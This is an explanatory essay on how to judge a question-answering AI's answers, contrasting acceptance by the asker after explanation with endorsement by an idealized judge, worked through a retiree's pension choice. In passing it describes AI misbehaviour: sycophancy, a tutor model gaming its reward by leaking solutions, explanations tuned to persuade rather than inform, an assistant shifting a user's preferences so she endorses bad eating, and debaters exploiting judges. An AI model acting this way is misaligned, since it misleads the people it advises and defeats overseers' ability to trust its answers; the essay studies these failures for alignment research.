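# Judging an AI's Answers: Acceptance by the Real Asker After Explanation or Endorsement by an Idealized Judge

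## What a question-answering AI is asked to achieve

Anyone who trains a question-answering AI, or acts on its answers, needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and truth is only part of what makes an answer good. Writers on AI safety have considered two standards that might cover the rest. Under the first, an answer's quality depends on whether the person who asked accepts it after hearing it explained. Under the second, it depends on whether a hypothetical judge who is better informed and more careful would endorse it.

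The safety literature calls a question-answering AI an oracle. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, and counts a calculator as a narrow one. Oracles are appealing partly because they leave the acting to people. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the answers inform what users decide to do, and that a prediction can change the odds of the event it concerns. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail may help cause the failure.

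Answering questions is a large part of what today's chatbots do. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages to ChatGPT seek advice or information, while 40% ask the model to carry out a task. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move. About 11% of those requests for guidance concerned personal finance. Anthropic also cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to follow an AI's guidance, whether the stakes are low or high. Some users told Claude that they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they may have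 no second opinion to check a bad answer against.

### How a standard enters training

Developers build a standard for good answers into an AI system, so the standard matters before anyone relies on the system's answers. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about a governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. To make such a model give usable answers, developers reward some responses over others, so they must decide which responses deserve the reward.

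The method that made human judgment the target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train the model to reply in question-and-answer form. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally they let the first model generate many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual reward model gives each answer to a question *x* a number *r*, and treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

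P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

Fitting the model means choosing *r* to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so being true raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters recognize the answer as true and prefer it for that reason.

Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often incorrect. It is the better of the answers shown, perhaps because it is clearer or less wrong, but both may be mistaken. The rater is usually a paid worker and need not be the person who wrote the question. Researchers have not settled whether the same person should do both jobs. One reason to separate the jobs is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. "Train on human judgment" therefore doesn't specify whose judgment to use or under what conditions people should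 form it.

RLHF is now one part of a larger process. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer against a known solution or run a test, and reward the model for passing. For open-ended tasks, recent work has turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model applies to each response (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on writing, instruction-following and 3,000 requests for help with decisions. A language model wrote a weighted list of criteria from each prompt alone. A judge model then gave each criterion 1 point if the response met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it did not. The reward included the weighted average of these points and an overall score for the response, and simple programs checked hard constraints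 such as length.

This worked without human preference labels or reference answers, and it raised the scores of all four models that Weng and colleagues trained. But it still depends on a judgment about what makes an answer good, made when the rubric is written rather than when the answer is read. If one criterion for a piece of financial advice is "explains the risk of outliving the money" and another is "respects the user's stated wish for flexibility", the weights on the two already reflect a view about what good advice is.

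### What truth leaves open

Developers might avoid these problems by training for truth directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, a predictor that would take a statement that is either true or false and return the probability that it is true, given the evidence. Its training data would keep "someone claimed that x" separate from "x", so that it treats what people write as evidence to be explained instead of simply learning to repeat it. Developers would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, including pleasing users or being believed. It could still be wrong because of poor data or too little computing power.

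Such a predictor needs a statement to work on, but people ask questions, and turning a question into a statement can be hard. "How many universities are located in Cambridge?" has one answer for England and another for Massachusetts. "Who is the king of France?" can't be truthfully answered with a name, because France has no king. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) examines questions like these from a Reddit forum where people may ask anything. One person asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors, and the reply discussed medical school and who may use the title. The reply could be entirely true and still fail, because the asker wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines. Someone else asked why the TI-84, a calculator common in schools, is still "so huge", meaning its physical size, and received an explanation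 of its popularity.

Srikanth and colleagues call a question poorly posed when an answerer, even after reasoning about what the asker probably means, cannot find a dominant interpretation. On this definition, the fault lies in the relation between the wording and an information need that the asker may have only half formed, since people often ask because they know too little to ask well. Human answerers tended to pick one reading and negotiate from there, while language models gave answers aimed at many readings at once. The asker's reply showed whether an answer had met the need, but askers replied to only 7% of the comments. By a language model's classification, 11.9% of those replies indicated that the need was met, 9.4% indicated that it was not, and the rest gave no clear sign.

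Even a clear question usually has more than one true answer. If someone asks how to treat a headache, an AI could truthfully list every compound known to relieve pain or say that most headaches pass. Which answer to give depends on what the asker is trying to do.

### The retiree's question

A 65-year-old woman is about to retire, and her employer offers her pension as either a lump sum of $300,000 now or an annuity of $1,600 a month for life. She asks an AI which she should take. This case is invented, but thousands of Americans face this kind of choice in a given year, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and MIT Sloan reports that people already use ChatGPT for retirement planning.

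According to the bureau's guide *Pension lump-sum payouts*, the annuity provides steady income for life, while the lump sum gives the retiree control over how to invest the money and when to spend it. The lump sum also makes her responsible for managing the money and exposes her to fraud, bad investment advice, poor markets and the chance of outliving her savings. The CFPB's *Key tips to consider if choosing a lump sum pension payout* warns that this is a one-time choice, so she cannot switch later.

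Much of the answer depends on facts she may not have. Good health or a family history of long life favors the monthly payments, while a terminal illness may favor the lump sum. *Annuity or lump sum*, a page from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (the federal agency that insures private pensions), adds her living expenses, savings, debts, other income, taxes, and skill as an investor, including how that skill may change as she ages. Her employer may be little help. The CFPB cites a government report that found many retirees get no information from their employers about the choice's long-term financial impact.

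The answer also depends on reasoning that she may or may not follow. The easiest calculation divides $300,000 by $1,600. The monthly payments overtake the lump sum after about 187 months, when she is 80, so the annuity looks better if she expects to live longer than that. But if the lump sum earns 4% a year and she draws $1,600 from it every month, it lasts about 295 months, until she is 89. That moves the break-even point back nine years, before accounting for tax. However, the 4% is not guaranteed, and the annuity keeps paying if she outlives the lump sum. Someone who expects to die at 85 might therefore still sensibly choose the annuity as insurance against living to 97. A retiree who is comfortable with the division but has never heard of insuring against a long life could find this last step baffling, or suspect a sales pitch.

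The answer also depends on what she cares about. Kiplinger's *Lump Sum vs Monthly Pension Checks* discusses a retiree's health and wish to leave an inheritance together, since many pensions stop paying when the retiree dies. If she is married, she may be able to choose an annuity that continues to pay her spouse, typically in exchange for a smaller monthly amount. An actuary can't look up how much of her own income she should give up for her husband's security or for a bequest to her children, so two women with the same health, savings and tax bill could need different answers to the same question.

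A predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues describe could help with parts of this, such as estimating the probability that she lives past 89 or that a given portfolio lasts until then. But whether "You should take the annuity" is true, if it can be true or false at all, depends on how her aims weigh against each other, and she may never have weighed them.

No one has a correct answer to check the advice against, either. The outcome won't be known for decades, and even then it will be a poor measure of the advice. If she takes the annuity and dies at 68, the lump sum would have left more money to her heirs, but the recommendation may have been sound given what anyone knew when she was 65. No one will see what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Anthropic has thousands of transcripts of such conversations, but it still lists what good guidance from an AI means, and how to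 measure it, among its open questions.

### Two candidate standards

The acceptance-after-explanation standard counts an answer as good if the person who asked the question accepts it after someone explains it to her. The idealized-judge standard counts it as good if a hypothetical evaluator with more information, time or skill than any real one would endorse it.

The idealized judge is often an improved version of the asker. In an early example, Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a box that answers yes-or-no questions at least as reliably as some reference human, and a machine that consults the box to decide what to do. For each decision, the machine asks the box which option its user would judge best after thinking about the machine's situation "at great length". Christiano allows the user to grow smarter or develop new branches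 of science during this imaginary deliberation.

In the pension case, acceptance after explanation requires someone to explain the recommendation to the retiree, including the break-even ages and insurance, and then find out whether she agrees. The idealized-judge standard depends on what she would conclude if she knew her medical prospects and tax position, fully understood the mathematics, and had as much time as she wanted to think about her husband and children.

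## Acceptance by the asker after an explanation

Suppose the AI recommends the annuity and spends two minutes explaining the break-even ages, and the retiree agrees. That evening her brother tells her how well he has done with his own lump sum, and she changes her mind. Whether she accepted the answer depends on which moment counts and on what she should have heard by then, and the short definition of acceptance after explanation specifies neither.

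Written out in full, acceptance is a relation among six things:

Accepts(p, q, a, e, c, t)

An answer *a* to question *q* meets this standard when the asker *p* accepts it at time *t*, after hearing explanation *e* under conditions *c*. The conditions include who explains, how long the explanation lasts, whether anyone presents the opposing case, and what the asker must do to count as accepting.

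Question-and-answer websites already use a loose version of acceptance by the asker. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* describes the rule on a large site for programmers, where the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The mark means only that the answer worked for that person. Some askers never mark an answer, and others leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. On Microsoft's site, too, only the author of a question can accept an answer, and the accepted answer is not always the best one. Both sites fix the asker, the question and the answer, but they let the answer's writer decide what to explain and the asker decide when to accept.

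### Setting the conditions

The AI that produced an answer is the obvious choice to explain it, since it may have information about its own reasoning that nobody else has. But if developers reward that AI when the asker accepts its answer, they favor explanations that persuade her, whether or not they inform her. An independent adviser avoids this problem but may be wrong about why the AI gave that answer.

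Acceptance also depends on how much time is allowed for the explanation. Two minutes is enough to explain the simple break-even calculation, but probably not the idea of insuring against a long life. A short limit therefore makes the asker less likely to accept answers that need long explanations, including correct ones. With no limit, the asker may agree just to end the conversation.

One solution is to let the person decide when to stop. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to help people work out how they want an AI agent to behave. Each person comments on examples of the agent's behavior. The model guesses which features the person cares about and suggests others to consider, and the person responds. This repeats until the person confirms that their view is stable. In two studies with 30 participants between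 them, the system predicted people's judgments 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. But to save time, each participant was allowed only one round, so the studies don't show how long a view takes to settle.

The conditions for acceptance must also specify whether the asker hears opposing arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems take turns making short statements and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about where to go on vacation. One system recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the asker's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. An asker who stopped after two statements might well choose Bali, while one who heard the third would probably choose Alaska, so the conditions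 must also specify the number of turns.

Finally, "accept" could mean believing the answer, acting on it, or agreeing that it addresses the question. The retiree may believe the annuity is better but take the lump sum because her son needs money now, or take the annuity without believing it is better because the deadline is tomorrow. She may also agree that the AI answered her question but think the answer is wrong. Belief is the best starting point for judging answers, because action depends on deadlines and family pressures unrelated to an answer's quality, and an answer can address the question but still be false.

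### Four readings

Even with the conditions fixed, "accepts the answer once someone explains it" doesn't specify which explanation. It has at least four readings.

| Reading | The answer is good if |
|---|---|
| Some explanation | there is at least one explanation after which the asker would accept it |
| The explanation given | the asker accepts it after the explanation she actually receives |
| Every accurate explanation | the asker would accept it after any accurate explanation |
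| Explanation and rebuttal | the asker accepts it after hearing an explanation and the best available case against it |

The some-explanation reading is too weak. Suppose the annuity is the wrong choice for this retiree, and each explanation has a 20% chance of getting her to accept it anyway. If an AI makes five independent attempts, the chance that she accepts at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

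Suppose an asker has a 20% chance of accepting an incorrect answer after each attempt to explain it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the asker accepts it at least once is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Repetition also helps correct answers, but they have less room to improve. If a correct answer has a 60% chance per attempt, five attempts raise that to 99%. The difference between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 40 percentage points after one attempt to 32 after five and about one after twenty.

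Attempts to persuade the same person are not really independent, since she may become more resistant after rejecting two explanations. But an AI can instead try many explanations on simulated people during training and learn which kinds they accept, so that she hears only one that is likely to persuade her. This also weakens the explanation-given reading, because the single explanation she receives may be the product of thousands of trials.

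Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory that helps show what a rebuttal adds. NP is the class of problems where, if the answer is yes, some short proof would convince a checker with limited computing power. The some-explanation reading has the same form, but a false answer may well have an explanation that a person would accept, while a false claim in NP has no proof that the checker would accept. A debate before an equally limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The extra power comes from the opponent, because an explanation now has to survive every possible reply. The result assumes optimal debaters and a judge who makes no mistake about the simple claim on which the debate ends, neither of which is guaranteed in human debates.

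The reading that requires the asker to accept an answer after every accurate explanation protects against omission. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI truthfully reporting that a strategy will reduce cancer, without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. Another accurate explanation would include the deaths, and the asker would reject the strategy. But this reading is too strict as it stands, because an accurate explanation can be useless, such as Armstrong's example of a statement about the ratios of several obscure proteins, which could be true and mean nothing to a layperson. A correct answer would fail if one such explanation baffled the retiree.

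Allowing only accurate explanations that the asker can follow would solve this. But nobody can give one person every such explanation and record a fresh reaction to each, so this reading depends on hypothetical reactions, much as the idealized-judge standard does.

Acceptance after an explanation and a rebuttal is therefore the most demanding reading that still rests on something the asker actually did. But it depends on the quality of the rebuttal, because a weak opponent adds little protection and a slick one can talk her out of a correct answer.

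### Approval, satisfaction and gratitude

Acceptance after explanation differs from several reactions that are easier to collect, such as a thumbs-up given on first reading a chatbot's reply. The person giving it approves of something, perhaps the reply's tone or length, but may not have examined the reasons.

An experiment in *RLHS* (2025) shows that people's first reactions can differ from their later ones. Participants consulted a language model, decided whether to buy something, and rated their satisfaction before and after learning what their decision would lead to. Satisfaction fell significantly among those who used a model trained on immediate feedback. At first, they had been marginally more satisfied than users of a model trained on feedback that took some later consequences into account.

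Neither rating measures acceptance after an explanation. People gave the first before they had the relevant information, and they based the second on outcomes that an adviser may be unable to foresee.

Satisfaction also concerns how someone feels about an exchange, so it can be low even when acceptance is high. If the AI explains that the retiree can't afford the bequest she has promised her children, she may accept this completely and still be miserable. Gratitude comes later still and depends partly on how long she lives. It also raises the separate problem of whether someone's later consent can justify having steered them.

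### Testing whether the asker understood

A person can accept an answer without understanding it or reject it despite understanding it, so developers who want informed acceptance need to test understanding separately.

Armstrong proposes an exam. An AI explains something to a person, who then answers a yes-or-no question about it, and the AI earns a reward if the person answers correctly. The question comes at random from a very large set, and the AI doesn't know in advance which one. The person's chance of passing therefore equals the share of the set that she could answer. If the set has billions of questions, the AI can't have her memorize the answers, so it has to give her some way of working them out.

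The retiree might be asked whether the lump sum would still last until she is 85 if it earned 2% a year instead of 4%. It would not, because at $1,600 a month it would run out after about 225 months, before she turned 84. Someone who had only memorized "the money lasts until 89" would get this wrong, while someone who understood that lower returns make the money run out sooner would have a good chance of getting it right.

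Many questions an AI could ask about its own predictions would be too technical for the person, so Armstrong adds a second AI to translate them into plain language. This second AI must not have the answers, or it could reveal them in the wording. Armstrong therefore gives it only the beliefs the first AI held before receiving some new evidence, and selects questions whose answers are close to 50–50 under those beliefs. Every question also appears in negated form, so the first AI can't succeed by telling the person always to answer "no". Since constant exams would be tedious, they happen only occasionally and without warning. An earlier version, *Humans as a truth channel*, suggests holding them in about one conversation in a thousand.

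A training experiment by Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, shows why the questions need to be a surprise. They trained a tutor model in conversations with a simulated student, and rewarded it according to how often the student could then solve a mathematics problem. The tutor had this problem in advance. With no penalty for bad teaching, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points. With a moderate penalty, it gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations and the success rate rose by 25.3 points, so giving away the solution looked like better teaching when judged by the student's success alone.

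A commenter on Armstrong's proposal pointed out a weakness in the exam. Most of the differences between what the AI believed before and after seeing the evidence may be trivial to a human, so a person could do well on a random selection of questions and still miss the fact that matters most to her. The retiree might answer hundreds of questions about interest rates correctly without realizing that her husband will receive nothing if she dies first. Armstrong acknowledged the problem but had no solution.

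Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people understand the AI itself. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to infer its answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, people's inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how accurate their inferences were (about 0.01). Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to win human approval might not make their explanations more informative.

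Those models are now old, and the test had no comparison with what people would have predicted without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added one. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason to have the AI that gave an answer explain it. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong.

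The predictors in that study were AI models, whereas Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people using explanations from GPT-4. With explanations, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a detail that seemed relevant but wasn't. The study is small, but judging these explanations by people's confidence would have greatly overstated how much they helped.

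Training models to explain themselves hasn't reliably solved this. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak AI predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models' confident, specific statements about what would change their behavior were often wrong.

These prediction tests measure how well the asker understands the AI, while Armstrong's exam measures how well the asker understands the subject. The retiree could understand pensions well and have no idea what the AI would tell her neighbor. She could also predict that the AI will always recommend annuities without understanding why anyone would want one. Her decision mostly requires an understanding of pensions, but understanding the AI helps her judge when to trust it on points she can't check.

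### Judging from the asker's final preferences

The time *t* is the hardest term to fix, because an explanation can change what the asker wants as well as what she knows. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging an interaction by the preferences the person has at the end of it. They call this constraint reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

Here τ is the whole interaction up to time *T*, including the AI's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and θ_T is the person's preferences at time *T*. *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is in hindsight, and is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The AI's behavior is acceptable only if *D* stays below the tolerance ε.

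Judging an answer by the asker's final preferences is appealing because people often think better of unwelcome advice once they have absorbed it. But any influence that changes the person's preferences to match the result also passes this test. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call judging from final preferences "carte blanche for influence incentives". In their example, a woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her bad eating habits. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start.

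An AI could likewise gradually persuade the retiree to care less about her husband's security. She could then look back and sincerely endorse an annuity that stops paying when she dies.

Judging by her original preferences isn't a good alternative, because she would have no way to learn that she had been wrong about what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and when. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

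Besides reflective endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require a limit on how far and how fast the AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline such as minimal intervention. They also require that the AI not be expected to increase the factual errors behind those preferences. These constraints would block much of what happened to Alice, but not necessarily a small push in a close decision. If the retiree is almost evenly torn between an income for herself and a bequest, a shift well within the limit could determine which she chooses.

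Their model tracks beliefs and preferences separately, which suggests a stricter check for question-answering. The explanation has worked if the retiree accepts the annuity because she has learned how long people live. But if she accepts it because she now cares less about her husband, someone should find out why. The distinction won't always be clear, because learning what widowhood costs could reasonably change what she wants.

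### Bad reasons, closed ears and welcome distractions

Suppose the retiree accepts the annuity because she thinks her children will inherit the payments. The annuity may still be right for her, but her reason is false. Accepts(p, q, a, e, c, t) has no term for reasons, so the answer passes on the explanation-given reading. A competent rebuttal or an exam question about what her children receive would probably expose the mistake, since many pensions stop paying at death.

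An asker who accepts an answer because the AI sounded confident is harder to detect, since she may have every fact right. One check would be to give similar people the same reasons in a more hesitant tone and see whether fewer accept. Experiments on persuasive wrong answers suggest that this kind of check is worthwhile.

Another retiree closes the chat as soon as she sees the word "annuity", because a salesman once cheated her. If this counts as a rejection, a correct answer counts as bad because of what the salesman did. On a careless version of the every-accurate-explanation reading, she would count as accepting the answer, because she has heard no explanation and so has rejected none. It is better to treat the answer as unjudged under this standard until she has listened to an explanation.

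Developers can't ignore askers who leave before the explanation when they add up the results. Suppose that out of 100 askers, 45 accept, 15 reject and 40 leave early. The acceptance rate among those who listened is 75%. If everyone had listened, it could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%, and the people who left may be the most likely to object.

An asker may also welcome a reply that doesn't answer her question. Joe Collman, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, imagines a debate about what 2 + 2 equals. One debater says "4". The other ignores the question and describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction. The judge is told to choose the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares about consequences may choose the more valuable reply. Collman expects very capable debaters to exploit this often, because the most useful thing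 they could say will rarely have much to do with the question.

One commenter objected that the judge could use the valuable information and still name "4" as the correct answer. Collman anticipates this, arguing that the judge's choice also trains the system, so the judge may reward the unrelated reply to encourage more like it. That could be good for the world on a given occasion, but developers could no longer direct the system by choosing its questions. A reply free to cover any topic also has more room to exploit the judge's biases.

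Collman considers limiting answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list. This would largely remove the problem in practice, but sometimes the only safe answer is to point out a mistake in the question. If the letter offering the retiree $300,000 is a scam, "lump sum" and "annuity" are both bad answers, and she needs to be told so.

The asker can distinguish the two cases if she judges separately whether she believes the reply and whether it addresses her question. The warning about the letter passes on both counts, because it shows that her question rests on a false assumption. If the AI instead told her about an excellent treatment for her arthritis, she might believe it, act on it and be grateful, but she still wouldn't know what to do about her pension.

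## Endorsement by an idealized judge

A retiree who has never heard of insuring against a long life can accept the annuity for that reason only if someone teaches her the idea in the time available. The idealized-judge standard doesn't require her to learn it, because the recommendation is good if someone who already understood the idea, and had the facts and time to apply it, would endorse it. This judge is hypothetical, so whoever defines the standard can make her as knowledgeable as they like. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how much knowledge to give her.

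### From ideal observer to ideal adviser

In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith suggested that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter would see it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, contrasts this spectator with a much more idealized one that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. On Firth's theory, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture them all vividly. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that people cannot find out how such a being would react and may have no reason to care. Ben-Moshe prefers a spectator that real people could construct from their own experience of judging others and being judged.

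Firth's observer judges on everyone's behalf, but other philosophers idealized the particular person whose good is in question. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls these views full-information accounts and counts Richard Brandt's (1979) and Peter Railton's (1986) among them. These accounts start from the fact that people often want things that turn out badly for them. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. On a full-information account, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew about the incompatibility.

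Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements for an idealized person accumulate. She needs greater intellectual powers to understand the facts. She also needs experience of every life open to her, because she may not know how a way of life would affect her until she has tried it. She may then have little in common with her actual self. Shemmer imagines a laborer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard theorem is little evidence of what would be good for the laborer.

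Railton's solution was to consider what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) similarly treats the idealized self as an adviser rather than an example to copy. Smith also required that everyone's basic desires converge once idealized in this way, because he wanted morality to be objective. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) keeps much of the theory but rejects his earlier account of what makes basic desires open to rational criticism. Pension advice doesn't need convergence. If two retirees care about different things, their idealized selves can recommend different pensions without either being wrong.

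### Whose judgment, and improved in what way

The term "idealized judge" leaves open whose judgment to idealize. The judge could be an impartial expert, such as an actuary with perfect mortality tables and complete knowledge of tax law, or the retiree asking the question, given the same knowledge. The two would agree on whether $300,000 will last until she is 85 at a given rate of return. They might disagree about which pension she should take, because the actuary can't look up her priorities. The idealized retiree starts with the right aims, although she may revise them as she gains that knowledge.

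This standard also leaves open what to improve in the judge. The judge could have more information, more time, more skill or a calmer temper, and each could change the verdict. More information is the least obvious improvement, because a judge can know too much to be a good guide for an AI that knows less.

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an AI that estimates how an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The AI has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the AI crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing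 1, a detour at least 0.995 and a collapse 0, the AI takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

Pension advice can go wrong in the same way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the retiree will die early enough for the lump sum to leave her family slightly better off, and a 40% chance that she will outlive the money and struggle. A judge who knows when she will die and endorses whichever option turns out better has a 60% chance of endorsing the lump sum. An AI that aims for endorsement will therefore recommend the lump sum, however badly she would fare in the other 40% of cases. Christiano suggests two corrections and would probably use both. The judge can endorse the choice that was best given what the AI knew, or grade each choice by how good or bad its consequences are.

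### A deliberation of any length

In Christiano's question-answering proposal on Arbital, the judge is an idealized version of the user. The machine uses its box to predict which option the user would favor after very long thought. To make this precise, Christiano defines the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, using examples of the real user's responses. He then defines a simple interactive environment in which this user can deliberate, with enough resources to simulate a whole civilization if that would help. Finally, the user outputs 0 or 1, and the machine takes the decision to which the box assigns the higher probability.

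To analyze the proposal, Christiano assumes that the user gives each outcome a value *U* between 0 and 1, then chooses at random so that

P(1) − P(0) = U(1) − U(0).

If recommending the annuity leads to an outcome worth 0.8 and recommending the lump sum leads to one worth 0.6, the user picks the annuity with probability 0.6 and the lump sum with probability 0.4. Because the choice is random, the probabilities reflect both which option is better and by how much.

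Christiano proves from this assumption that a rival machine could do better, as the user would eventually judge it, only if it were also better at answering questions about that judgment. The rival's advantage in answering correctly, summed over all its decisions, exactly equals its advantage in value. So if the imagined deliberation captures what the user values, a developer with the best available question-answering box can't improve on this design without building a better box.

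Nobody can run the deliberation to check whether this condition holds, and the user's experiences during it would be nothing like ordinary life. Christiano mentions that the imaginary user might become convinced they are in a simulation and behave erratically. In his later proposal on Arbital, he worries that very long thought could change someone's priorities, and prefers to ask what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. A few hours may be enough for a question about a pension but not for developing a new branch of science.

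### Considered judgment as a fixed point

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tries to get the benefits of very long thought from short periods of it. A person receives a question and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also put any question they like to a function *J*, which replies immediately. Write *R*(*J*) for the answers the person gives when they have *J* to help them. *J* is the person's considered judgment if

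J = R(J).

In other words, *J* answers any question as the person would after thinking for a few days with free access to *J*. Another few days of such reflection would not change the answer.

Christiano uses chess to show that this can give definite answers even though it looks circular, since the considered judgment about one question depends on the considered judgment about others. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position with White to move. The person needs to know the rules but doesn't need to play well. They list White's legal moves, perhaps 30 of them, and for each one ask *J* whether White can force a win from the resulting position. If the reply is yes for at least one move, the person answers yes. When it is Black's turn, the person answers yes only if *J* replies that White can still force a win after every legal move. If the game is already over,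 they read off the result.

We can show that *J* gets all these questions right by working backward from the end of the game. The person can judge finished games without help, and *J* gives the same answers as the person, so *J* is right about finished games. Given those correct answers, the person will be right about every position one move from the end, so *J* is too. The same reasoning applies to positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. *J* is therefore right about whether White has a winning strategy from the first move, even though the person never does anything harder than list moves and compare replies.

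The argument fails if games can go on forever. Two positions might each lead back to the other, so "White wins" could be a consistent answer for both even though the game is a draw. The person can avoid this by stating in each question how many moves are left before the game counts as drawn.

Most questions don't divide this neatly, but the person can still use *J* in similar ways. In the pension case, they could ask how long someone in the retiree's health is likely to live, what return a cautious investor can expect, and what a pension specialist would object to. They could also ask *J* how to approach the problem. To find the best of many plans, they can split them into two groups, ask *J* for the best in each, and compare those two. For a long calculation, they can do one step and put the result into a new question for *J*. A chain of such questions can add up to centuries of thought,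 even if each person in it thinks for no more than a few days.

However, thinking can't replace missing evidence. The person's considered judgment about exactly how much Mars weighs will be wrong if they can't get the necessary data. Christiano doesn't mind this, because a machine that asks what to do can be told to run an experiment. Similarly, the retiree's considered judgment might be that she should see a doctor before choosing, whereas Railton's fully informed self would already know the diagnosis.

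### Why a fixed point exists, and whether it is any good

At least one *J* always satisfies the definition, as long as *J* can answer at random. Christiano limits each question and answer to a file of at most one gigabyte, so both are finite in number. *J* is then a very long list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to each question. A small change in these probabilities makes only a small change in how likely the person is to give each answer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore applies. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and here that point is a *J* equal to *R*(*J*).

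A contrary person shows why *J* needs the randomness. Suppose that on one yes-or-no question, the person asks *J* the same question and gives the opposite answer. If *J* always replies "yes", the person answers "no", and vice versa, so no fixed reply is stable. But if *J* replies "yes" with probability *p*, the person answers "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, and the two probabilities are equal when *p* is one half.

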